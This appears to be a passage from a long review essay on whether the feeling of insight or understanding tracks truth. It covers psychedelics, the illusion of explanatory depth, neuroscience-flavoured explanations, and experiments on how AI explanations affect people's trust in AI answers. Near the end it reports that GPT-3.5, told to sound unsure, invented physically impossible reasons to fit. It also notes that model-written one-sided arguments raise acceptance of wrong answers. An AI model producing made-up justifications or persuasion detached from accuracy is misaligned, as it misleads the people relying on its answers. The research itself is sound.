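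In active inference, general beliefs held at higher levels of the brain normally keep unexpected signals from lower levels in check. Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston proposed in *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (2019) that psychedelics reduce the brain's confidence in these beliefs, which gives the unexpected signals more influence. A man who has always assumed that his father disliked him might, for a few hours, hold this belief loosely enough to consider other possibilities.

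Next, people have more insights, and the insights feel stronger. An early version of the paper, *The power of insight*, says that the brain's temporary "plasticity" under the drug increases both the number of insights and their precision, or the confidence the brain gives them.

Finally, as in the Eureka heuristic, the ideas that feel insightful are the ones that affect beliefs. If a drug weakens the influence of what a person already knows and gives more ideas high precision, the feeling still determines which ideas the person believes, but it is a less reliable guide to their accuracy.

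McGovern and colleagues also think that insights start as simplifications. When no new information is coming in, the brain looks for a simpler account that connects what it already knows. In the published *Peer Review File*, they quote advice from Friston that the simpler account loses some accuracy about past observations but may apply better to new ones. An idea can therefore feel illuminating because it connects many facts, even if some of the connections are wrong.

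*Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* gives the example of a woman with a scar on her hand who has the insight, during therapy, that her mother burned her with a cigarette when she was a baby. The idea explains the scar and feels true. Whether it is true would matter a great deal, but her mother is dead and can't be asked. What the woman believes may depend on how the therapist responds, and on whether anyone has told her beforehand that everything she sees will be the truth.

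Before publication, Hartmut Blank, a reviewer who works on false memories, found the model intuitive but so general that he doubted any result could count against it. Another reviewer thought the feeling of insight looked more like confidence in a finished belief than the surprise signal in the model. McGovern and colleagues replied that an insight can feel true but not change a person's beliefs until they have tested it, and conceded that active inference might not fit insight perfectly.

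Safron, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *On the varieties of conscious experiences*, question whether relaxed beliefs fully explain the effects of psychedelics. If the drugs only weakened expectations, they argue, people should see the world more accurately. Some evidence suggests that they do. The inside of a hollow mask normally appears to bulge outwards because people expect faces to, and Caporuscio (2022), in *Belief Now, True Belief Later*, cites research in which people on psychedelics saw the mask more accurately than others did. But people on psychedelics also see patterns in random noise, which suggests that their expectations are overriding their senses. Safron and colleagues propose that psychedelics can strengthen beliefs as well as relax them, and that relaxation may dominate mainly when the drug stimulates its receptor very strongly.

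Either effect could lead to a false insight, because relaxed beliefs might fail to rule out a bad idea and strengthened ones might make a person see meaning that isn't there. The two effects should produce different false insights, since strengthening should favour ideas that the person already half believed.

Researchers have tested parts of this in people. *Pivotal mental states* describes brain-wave recordings in which DMT quickly shifted activity from mainly top-down to mainly bottom-up, at about the time people began to feel the drug. Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues (2025), in *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*, measured beliefs directly and found that people had less confidence in negative beliefs about themselves four weeks after 25 mg of psilocybin. Both findings support the first step of the model, but the idea that the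 insights that follow are more often false is still theory. Researchers could test it directly by giving people a psychedelic or a placebo, setting them problems with known answers, and comparing how often wrong answers felt like insights under each.

### Do people's beliefs change?

The best evidence concerns metaphysical beliefs, or beliefs about what reality is ultimately made of. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) surveyed people before they attended a psychedelic ceremony, then four weeks and six months after it. They used nine statements to measure how far each person rejected physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. One statement was that another realm exists beyond the physical world.

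People moved away from physicalism by a third of a standard deviation after four weeks (d = 0.33) and by nearly half of one after six months (d = 0.46). First-time psychedelic users moved further (d = 0.53 and 0.73). They moved towards dualism, which holds that mind and matter are separate, and panpsychism, which holds that everything has some form of consciousness.

Although 866 people filled in the survey, the comparisons over time rest on only 122, and those who kept answering may have been those most affected. There was also no comparison group that attended a ceremony without taking a drug, which matters because the other people present seem to have influenced the changes in belief. In Timmermann and colleagues' statistical model, people who felt more emotionally in tune with the rest of the group changed their beliefs more, and the strength of this link depended on how readily they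 generally conformed to their peers. Belief in fate also rose after the ceremony, but across the whole sample the rise had gone by six months. Timmermann and colleagues suggest that psychedelic culture keeps reinforcing ideas about other realms more than it reinforces fatalism. If so, some of the lasting change may come from what people hear and read in the months afterwards.

A clinical trial provided the missing comparison. Patients with depression received either psilocybin therapy (30 people) or six weeks of escitalopram, a standard antidepressant (29 people). The psilocybin group moved away from physicalism (d = 0.45), while the escitalopram group showed no reliable change (d = 0.2). The difference between the groups was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.041), which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-tailed test, p would be about 0.08,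 so the trial supports the survey only weakly.

Jylkkä, Krabbe and Jern (2024), in *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics*, asked which of these beliefs go with feeling better. They gave 42 statements to 701 people who had taken psychedelics at least once. People who agreed more with idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, tended to use psychedelics more often, to have had psychological insights during a past experience, and to report greater wellbeing. Rejecting physicalism in general did not link drug use to wellbeing in the same way. Participants answered only once, so the survey can't establish causation. Idealists may be more drawn to psychedelics, or contented people may find idealism more appealing. The researchers also had not included wellbeing in their preregistered plan.

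None of this shows that the new beliefs are false, since people also change their minds when they learn something true. Jylkkä and colleagues point out that several metaphysical theories can fit the same scientific facts, so it is very hard to establish that one is wrong. A belief in telepathy is different, because an experiment could in principle refute it. Nobody can calculate a hit rate or a false positive rate for metaphysical insights without knowing which ones are true, so the studies can only establish that the drug experience persuades people.

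### The comforting delusion debate

For some patients the beliefs may be part of the treatment. Psilocybin can relieve distress in people who are dying, and some of them come away feeling that consciousness continues after death. The journalist Michael Pollan wondered whether the therapy was "foisting a comforting delusion on the sick and dying". Letheby (2021), in *Naturalistic Entheogenics*, turns this worry into an argument:

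1. Naturalism is true. The mind is physical, and there are no gods, angels or souls.
2. If psychedelic therapy leaves people with a poor grasp of the truth, doctors should hesitate to recommend it.
3. If naturalism is true, psychedelic therapy does leave people with a poor grasp of the truth.
4. Therefore, doctors should hesitate to recommend it.

Some defenders of the therapy reject the first premise and hold that patients really encounter another reality. Others reject the second because they care more about relieving suffering than about whether the patient's beliefs are accurate. Letheby accepts both for the sake of argument and rejects the third. He thinks the therapy works mainly by changing how patients see themselves, and some patients recover without any vision of a cosmic mind. Pollan had a psilocybin experience that met the standard criteria for a mystical one, but he didn't come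 to believe in anything supernatural.

Letheby also cites a survey in which psychological insight predicted improvements in depression and anxiety better than mystical experience did. More than 95% of respondents said they had discovered ways to see their problems more clearly. But the questionnaire measures whether people felt they had learned something, so it can't separate true insights about themselves from false ones. Letheby half acknowledges this when he writes of "gaining, or seeming to gain" new information.

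Timmermann and colleagues found that patients who responded to psilocybin had moved further from physicalism than patients who responded to escitalopram. This finding compares one drug with another, so it doesn't show that the change in belief helped anyone recover.

Recovery also does not show that an insight was true. *These aren't the beliefs you're looking for* (Blaise, 2026) argues that loosening someone's beliefs could just as easily make their distress worse, and that the therapy helps only because the experience usually brings positive feelings. If this is right, a comforting falsehood might help a patient as much as a truth.

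Caporuscio also objects that if psychedelics loosen beliefs of every kind, insights about oneself should be no more reliable than insights about the universe. Letheby admits that the drugs produce both genuine and "placebo" insights about the self, and that patients can only try to tell them apart later, when sober.

Caporuscio's own defence is that a belief about oneself can become true. She imagines Maria, who has always kept people at a distance and becomes convinced during a psychedelic session that she deeply wants human connection. This may be false at first, but if Maria starts opening up to her family, months later she may want and enjoy their company. Her new belief about the nature of time can't become true this way, because nothing she does will affect time. Caporuscio allows that patients can also check their insights in the sober months afterwards, but she thinks the change in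 behaviour matters more.

This is a good reason to take such insights seriously in therapy. It is a weaker reason to trust the feeling that came with them, since Maria felt she was discovering a fact that didn't yet exist. The same process can also do harm. Caporuscio warns that someone who comes out of a bad trip convinced they can never be happy may live in a way that makes that true.

Some drug-induced insights are correct. *How do psychedelics impact people with a history of non-affective psychosis?* reports interviews in which six people described realising, during a psychedelic experience, that their hallucinations or delusions were false. One man took DMT while psychotic and got the message during the trip that he should see a doctor, because he was trusting his own mind and it wasn't reliable. He went, received antipsychotic medication and recovered. Another realised that the voices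 he heard weren't real, but he also remembered being told that "psychosis isn't a real thing", which would be dangerous for a patient to believe. A handful of interviews can't show how often such insights are right, and psychedelics carry serious risks for people with psychosis.

Jylkkä argues that people shouldn't presume mystical insights false merely because science doesn't confirm them. In his view, science describes how things behave and relate to one another, but not what they are in themselves. Their own consciousness is the only thing people know in itself, and they know it directly, by having it. A psychedelic might therefore make someone more aware of what their own consciousness is like, which would be consistent with naturalism.

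A mystic's claims about the rest of the world are harder to justify. People can trust their eyes because objects affect what they see, but Jylkkä finds no comparable link between a mystical experience and the universe at large. To a neuroscientist, the experience is a process in one person's brain. Jylkkä concludes that mystical claims may be compatible with naturalism but that nobody can verify them.

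## Why do people feel they understand things they cannot explain?

The sense of understanding that follows a brief aha moment can last for years if nobody tests it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested people's sense of understanding by asking them to explain how ordinary devices such as zips and can openers work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a device than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overrate how well one can explain how something works. Their participants were judging what they already knew, but later researchers have also given people explanations, including some from ChatGPT, and asked how much they think they have understood.

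### Explaining a watch

In an invented example, a man rates how well he understands how a quartz watch keeps time, from 1 (very little) to 7 (very thoroughly). He has worn one for years and knows that it contains a battery and a crystal, so he picks 5. A researcher then asks him to write out every step from one movement of the second hand to the next, and how each step causes the one after it. He writes that the battery makes the crystal vibrate and that the vibrations move the hand. Then he gets stuck, because he has heard that the crystal vibrates thousands of times a second, but the hand moves only once a second. (A circuit in the watch typically counts 32,768 vibrations, then sends one pulse to a tiny motor.) He rates his understanding again and picks 3.

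*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes Rozenblit and Keil's own procedure, which was longer. Participants first learned to use the rating scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated their understanding of 48 items and wrote explanations of four. After that, they answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism should get right, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding one last time.

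The average drop can be much smaller than the man's. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three online experiments with 831 people in total. In the first, people rated their understanding of a device at 3.99 on average before explaining it and 3.60 afterwards, a drop of a fifth of a standard deviation.

People overestimate their knowledge of mechanisms. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, report that this illusion is much smaller for facts, such as national capitals, and stories, such as film plots, and absent for procedures, such as cooking pasta. So the illusion doesn't seem to be just general overconfidence, which should affect all these kinds of knowledge.

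Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate their understanding of how devices work more than their knowledge of facts or procedures. People can see some of a device's parts and forget about the hidden ones. They may also mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it does it. An explanation has no obvious end, since each step has further steps beneath it, whereas anyone who tries to name the capital of Portugal finds out at once whether a name comes to mind. People also explain how a watch works far less often than they follow a procedure such as cooking pasta, so they have fewer chances to discover what they don't know.

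*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that the question "How does this work?" is ambiguous, which may explain part of the illusion. Someone who asks it about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to connect a phone, not how short-range radio works. People who rate their understanding highly may just mean that they know how to use the device.

Meyers and colleagues' figures fit this. In their second experiment, they used the same six devices as in the first but told people from the start that "understanding" meant being able to give the whole causal chain. Initial ratings averaged about 3.5, compared with 4.0 in the first experiment. The clearer question seems to have lowered ratings by about as much as writing an explanation did, although the two experiments had different participants.

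### Explaining one thing and doubting another

The usual explanation for the drop in confidence is that people discover gaps in their knowledge as they write. If so, someone who gets stuck explaining watches should lose confidence about watches but not about helicopters. Meyers and colleagues tested this by asking people to rate their understanding of six topics, explain one, and then rate all six again. In the second and third experiments, a separate group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

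| | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, topic explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| Experiment 1, other topics | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| Experiment 2, topic explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Experiment 2, other topics | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Experiment 2, copied text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3, topic explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| Experiment 3, other topics | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
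| Experiment 3, copied text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Ratings fell at least as much for topics that people hadn't explained, even when the topics weren't alike. The third experiment mixed zips and speedometers with snow, earthquakes, immigration and trade with China. People who explained how a speedometer works rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher afterwards, but rated their understanding of every other topic lower.

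This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose confidence only where they have found a gap. Meyers and colleagues offer two alternatives. People may have a separate illusion about each topic, but failing to explain one topic makes them feel ignorant in general, and they apply that feeling to the other topics. Or people may have no special illusion about explanations, only a general overconfidence that any failed explanation reduces.

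To test whether people lose confidence because they fail to explain something, researchers can ask them to explain something easy. In an unpublished study that Meyers and colleagues describe, Roeder and Nelson found that explaining how to boil an egg lowered people's ratings of their understanding of other topics about as much as explaining harder things did. Most people can explain how to boil an egg, so if the result is right, the effort of giving a full explanation may be enough to make people doubt themselves. But Roeder and Nelson had no group that explained nothing, and some of the drop may have come from rating the same thing twice. In groups that copied instead of explaining, rating twice produced sometimes half or more of the drop.

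These experiments provide surprisingly little evidence that explaining a topic exposes ignorance of that same topic. In the second experiment, the drop after explaining was only 0.17 points larger than after copying, which barely reached significance on a one-tailed test (p = 0.046). In the third, the difference was 0.06 points. The effect on other topics was more robust. But fewer people finished the explaining task than the copying task, and those who gave up may have differed from those who stayed.

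The spread from one topic to another resembles how an aha about an anagram made people believe an unrelated claim about kangaroos. Here the feeling is ignorance, and people seem to take it as evidence about things they haven't just tried to explain. The lower rating may well be more accurate, since most people don't know how a sewing machine works, but they didn't reach it by checking what they know about sewing machines.

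### What makes a bad explanation satisfying

People also overrate explanations that others give them. In 2008, Deena Weisberg led a study, with Keil and others, that tested whether irrelevant brain science makes an explanation more satisfying. Participants read descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it.

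The reason given in a good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view to consider what someone else might know. A bad explanation only repeated the finding that people make more mistakes when they judge the knowledge of others. Half of the explanations also began with the claim that brain scans trace the curse of knowledge to frontal lobe circuitry "known to be involved in self-knowledge". This claim adds nothing, because it doesn't explain how the circuitry makes people misjudge what others know.

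Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding brain science made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when brain science was added.

Later work mostly supports this. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but reliable effect among laypeople. In the paper's own online study, 430 people rated explanations from −3 to +3. Including brain science raised the ratings given by people with little expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise rose.

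Their classroom results were different. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge, from −2 to +2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 by itself and 0.28 with brain science added. The bad one scored close to zero either way. These students may have known enough to find the added brain science annoying, but they all read about the same finding. Online, ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations, so a result from one finding may not apply to others.

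More worryingly, people in the online study rated good explanations only a little higher than bad ones, with averages of 0.89 and 0.20 on a seven-point scale. The bad ones explained nothing, yet even some experts gave them 2 or 3. Greater expertise made people less impressed by brain science, but it did not reliably make them better at telling a reason from a restatement.

*The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* found little evidence that brain pictures are especially persuasive, despite their reputation. It points out that Weisberg and colleagues, whom people sometimes cite for this claim, had used only words. Other additions do seem to make explanations more appealing. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a follow-up that began with 322 people, found that longer explanations were more satisfying, although several studies have ruled out length as the only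 reason brain science appeals. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that people also like explanations with more causes and explanations that give a natural event a purpose, as if rain fell in order to water plants. They are also more satisfied when an explanation includes an empty label, such as a technical name for the thing being explained.

A writer can add any of these to a false explanation as easily as to a true one.

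### The philosophers' dispute

The philosopher J. D. Trout concludes that the sense of understanding is no guide to whether an explanation is true. He traces much of it to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning the outcome, that one could have predicted it. On his view, an explanation is good if it describes the causes accurately, whether or not anyone finds it satisfying. Doctors who wrongly blamed illness on an imbalance of four bodily fluids presumably felt that they understood it.

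*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) uses Keil's experiments to argue that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding, and that this may be true of scientists too. Scientists have to give explanations in public and defend them, which should expose some gaps. But they also rely on models and technical terms that colleagues rarely ask them to spell out.

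Stephen Grimm defends the feeling of understanding as a response to how well an explanation fits what a person already believes about the world. If those beliefs are accurate, an explanation that fits them has a good chance of being right. If they are false, the feeling can mislead, just as a sound method of inference can lead to false conclusions from false premises without being at fault. The psychologists similarly claim that the feeling of insight works well when a person's knowledge is sound.

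Weisberg and colleagues' results fit Grimm's view quite well, since only the people who knew most about neuroscience avoided being fooled. Väth and colleagues' results fit it less well, because expertise didn't reliably help people see that a restatement explains nothing. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices. Even if Grimm is right, people can't tell from the feeling whether his condition holds.

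C. Thi Nguyen argues that because people don't have time to investigate everything, they use a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought about a question for long enough. This is usually sensible, but it lets anyone who can produce the feeling stop people from asking questions. A conspiracy theory does this by giving one tidy explanation for everything. A school or company can do it by reducing a complicated judgement to a single score. Because people stop investigating once things seem clear, they are unlikely to find any mistakes later.

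Grimm and Nguyen could both be right. The feeling of understanding can be a good guide when explanations are honest but fail when somebody designs explanations to produce it, just as a taste for sugar was a good guide to food until people made sweets. The brain science experiments show how easily a writer can do this, with one sentence about the frontal lobes. They don't show that the feeling ends inquiry, because participants only rated the explanations and couldn't ask for more.

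### What chatbots do to self-assessment

Before chatbots, researchers found that people who searched the internet for explanations overrated their own ability to explain things. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may mistake what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge. A chatbot might strengthen this effect because it supplies a finished answer instead of a page of links.

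Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, tested this with 102 university students and four questions, such as how zips work. They prepared a detailed explanation for each with ChatGPT. One group questioned a customised ChatGPT that returned these texts. Another read the same texts on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a control group read nothing. The students then rated how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated it.

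Ratings fell furthest in the ChatGPT group, by 0.54 points more than among students who read the same texts directly (p = 0.03) and 0.90 points more than in the control group. The direct readers' ratings therefore fell by about 0.36 points more than the control group's, so reading a good explanation may itself lead people to expect too much of themselves. This is plausible because, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners are especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them.

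*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the same experiment, adds that the ChatGPT group wrote less accurate explanations than the direct readers. The larger drop could therefore mean that the ChatGPT group started out more confident, or that they were about equally confident but learned less, perhaps because they read less carefully. Either way, they didn't notice how little they could explain until they tried. The experiment was small, with about 34 students per group if the groups were equal, and the groups differed in several ways that could have caused the result. For example, only the ChatGPT group typed questions and knew that an AI was answering.

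An undergraduate thesis from 2026 reports contrary evidence from two experiments, one with 223 college students and one with 290 people online. Half of the participants used ChatGPT to find answers to questions, and the other half thought about the answers without help. Everyone then rated how well they could answer new, unrelated questions, and the ChatGPT users were less confident.

This is the opposite of what the research on internet search would predict. Perhaps a full, polished answer makes people's own knowledge look poor, or people feel better prepared after spending several minutes thinking for themselves. The thesis can't distinguish between these explanations, because no group read the same answers without ChatGPT. It is student work, but it has more participants than Aslanov and Felmer's study, and its result doesn't contradict theirs. A student might overrate her understanding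 of zips after reading ChatGPT's account and also feel that she knows little about earthquakes without ChatGPT.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 reasoning problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. Participants averaged 13.0 correct answers but thought they had 16.5. ChatGPT did help them, since more than 3,500 people in an earlier study averaged only 9.5 on the same problems without it.

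People's confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether it was right. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, choosing the one with higher confidence would identify the right answer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In a second study, with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues added a group without AI and paid a bonus for accurate estimates. ChatGPT users still overestimated their scores, according to Dolan's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (2025). Because it was replicated, this is the best supported of the findings on overconfidence. But readers can easily mistake it for a finding about what people think of their own minds.

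Fernandes and colleagues asked how many problems people solved "using the AI", so the answer depended on what people thought of ChatGPT as well as of themselves. In the first study, most of the error seems to have been about ChatGPT. People thought it would have solved 17.7 of the problems alone, but it averaged 13.7. They thought they would have solved 11.6 without it, about two more than people in the earlier study managed. They had predicted the same number before they started, so using ChatGPT hadn't raised their estimate of themselves. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024. People who trusted a current model just as much would probably be closer to the truth, because it would get more of the answers right.

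*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 people to predict their scores on a final test, and on average every group did better than it had predicted. People without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 points and people with ordinary AI help by 0.53, where the largest possible error was 6. The difference across all five groups was not significant (p = 0.22). Comparing just those two groups, using the published averages, would give a p-value of about 0.04. But they are one of ten possible pairs, so this is only a weak hint that AI raised people's estimates of their scores relative to how they did.

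People also tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones, so researchers can learn little about AI from the average error on one test without a comparison group. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of this research, argues that AI separates how well people perform from how well they think they perform, rather than simply making them more confident, which would be consistent with all of these results. A chatbot can improve someone's answers without improving their knowledge, so whether they seem overconfident depends partly on whether a researcher asks them to rate their answers or their knowledge.

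## Do AI explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

People's tendency to overrate their own knowledge would matter less if they could still tell when an AI was wrong. Researchers test this by showing people an AI's answers, some right and some wrong, and asking which ones they accept. Participants receive both the answers and the explanations instead of producing them, so the results apply to AI explanations more directly than most puzzle research does. Explanations usually make people accept more answers, including wrong ones. But on one set of logic questions, they also made people much better at catching the AI's mistakes.

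### Arguments for an answer, and against it

Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but would struggle to check the answer. Each person judged eight answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1 to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

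Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text R1 writes before it answers, and the third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini. For the fourth, another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote an argument that the answer was right, whether or not it was. For the fifth, V3 wrote one argument that the answer was right and another that it was wrong.

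Palod and colleagues report the hit rate, which they call recall, and the share of accepted answers that were right, which they call precision. Because half of all the answers were right, these two figures also give the false positive rate:

false positive rate = recall × (1/precision − 1)

With no explanation, recall was 60.9% and precision 53.3%, so people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers.

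| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Judgements correct | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 1.14 | 53.8% | – |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% | 1.28 | 58.3% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.44 | 60.4% | 72% |
| Summary of trace | 65% | 52% | 1.24 | 56.2% | 64% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 1.38 | 60.4% | 57% |

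The one-sided argument made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Only the two-sided explanation clearly made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and Palod and colleagues conclude that it alone improved people's ability to tell them apart. But people who read the reasoning trace made just as many correct judgements as those who read the two-sided explanation. The two groups seem to have been about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with the trace readers more willing to accept an answer. The two-sided explanation is still the better choice for someone who would lose a lot by acting on a wrong answer.

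The paper calls traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", which is too harsh. By its measure of false trust, people did worst with no explanation, when 47% of the answers they accepted were wrong. With explanations, the figure was between 41% and 44%, depending on the type.

None of these comparisons includes a significance test. Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a seven-point difference in either rate. Chance could therefore account for the two-sided explanation's effect on wrong answers. The rise in accepting right answers, from 61% to about 75%, is harder to attribute to chance.

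The two-sided version might work because readers who can't solve a problem may still notice that one of the arguments is weak. In one example, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The argument for its answer went through the calculation, while the argument against it listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve the result, without showing that the answer contained any. Debate between models relies on a similar idea. Knowledgeable readers may have less use for two-sided explanations, though. People who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80% of answers correctly with no explanation and only 61.5% with a two-sided one, but these groups were small.

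### Does feeling helped mean the answer is right?

Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the model reached its answer. The one-sided arguments did best, although a different model had written them after the answer was given.

We can use the published breakdown to test how well this sense of understanding separates right answers from wrong ones. People called the one-sided argument helpful for about 84% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.02. The ratio was 1.07 for summaries, 1.11 for two-sided explanations and 1.21 for reasoning traces. So people's feeling that an explanation had helped them understand was almost no evidence that the answer was right. Even on magic tricks, the aha feeling was a better signal, with a ratio of about 1.4.

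People's judgements still followed the feeling closely. Those who found a reasoning trace helpful accepted 87% of the answers, while those who didn't accepted 36%. Some of this gap may exist because people judged the answer first, and accepting it led them to call the explanation helpful.

### Persuasion without accuracy

If plain arguments make people accept more AI answers, more persuasive ones might increase acceptance further. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people and GPT-4o in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants read short profiles of real people and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only its prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive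 or extremely persuasive style.

People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). Persuasive wording didn't increase this further, and the effect tapered off in the extreme version, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. Accuracy didn't reliably change in any condition (p = 0.44), although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that persuasion would lower it. They looked into why relying more on a fairly good AI hadn't helped, and found that much of the increase was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling which ones to ignore.

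This task provides few facts for an explanation to use. One profile describes a 17-year-old who studies five to ten hours a week, has never failed a class and has missed school twice. An explanation can only present these facts as a case for "pass" or "fail". Either case would be easy to write, and nothing on the screen could show that it was mistaken.

### Where explanations worked

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten hard questions each, with GPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that GPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four.

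Students who saw only GPT-5's answers got 48.5% of the questions right. Students who also read its explanations got 72.5%, which was better than GPT-5's own 60%. They accepted its answer more often when it was right (89% against 62.5%) and picked the right option themselves more often when it was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%). Explanations written by human experts helped much less, and students who read them got 55.5%. Showing the probability GPT-5 gave to each option didn't help at all.

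Students also rated GPT-5's explanations the clearest, at 4.40 out of 5 compared with 3.70 for the experts', so the kind of explanation that felt clearest was also the most useful. How clear an explanation feels may therefore help people choose between kinds of explanation, but this result doesn't show that it could help a student tell which of GPT-5's answers were wrong.

Each group had only 20 students, and the figures for corrected errors come from four questions. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, which looks like a copying mistake, so it is unclear whether the error-correction result is significant. But the 24-point gain in accuracy is too large to dismiss, and it is the best evidence that explanations can make people more accurate as well as persuade them.

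The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people pick the shape that completes a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students first answered on their own. They then saw an AI's answer, followed by either a written explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from a specialised puzzle-solving model, and could change their own answer after each step. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose after the explanation. In a second experiment, with 100 students, those who read Claude's explanations corrected only 16% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

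Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than problems about shapes, and that the models and the quality of their explanations also differed. LSAT readers may also be able to check more, because each question contains everything needed to answer it and they can compare every sentence of the explanation with the text. The graduates judging chemistry answers often lacked the knowledge to check the explanations, and the people predicting exam results had nothing to compare the explanation with.

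The explanations also differed, which may matter just as much. On the LSAT questions, Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a sentence or two about every answer option and how it related to the argument. In the visual puzzles, they asked Claude to explain only its best choice. Students could therefore read GPT-5's comments on the right option even when it had chosen a different one. This is closer to a two-sided explanation than to an ordinary chatbot answer. Researchers could separate the two possibilities by showing LSAT readers only the explanation of the option GPT-5 chose.

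Verbal questions alone are probably not enough for people to tell right answers from wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT on LSAT problems scored slightly below ChatGPT's own average.

### Length and expressions of doubt

A chatbot's ordinary explanation does little to help readers judge whether its answer is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to read an AI's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

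People's estimates would pick out the right answer from a pair of one right and one wrong about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, would do so 75% to 78% of the time. Those probabilities therefore contained information about the models' mistakes that didn't reach the reader.

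The researchers then varied the explanations. Long ones, with a median of 115 words in the GPT-3.5 version, made people more confident than short ones of about 34 words, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, so it is a mistake to take length as a sign of careful thought. People did slightly worse with long explanations, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

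Wording also had a strong effect. People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure" and more when it began with "I am sure". The researchers assigned these phrases regardless of the model's actual confidence, and the models generated false reasons to match. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

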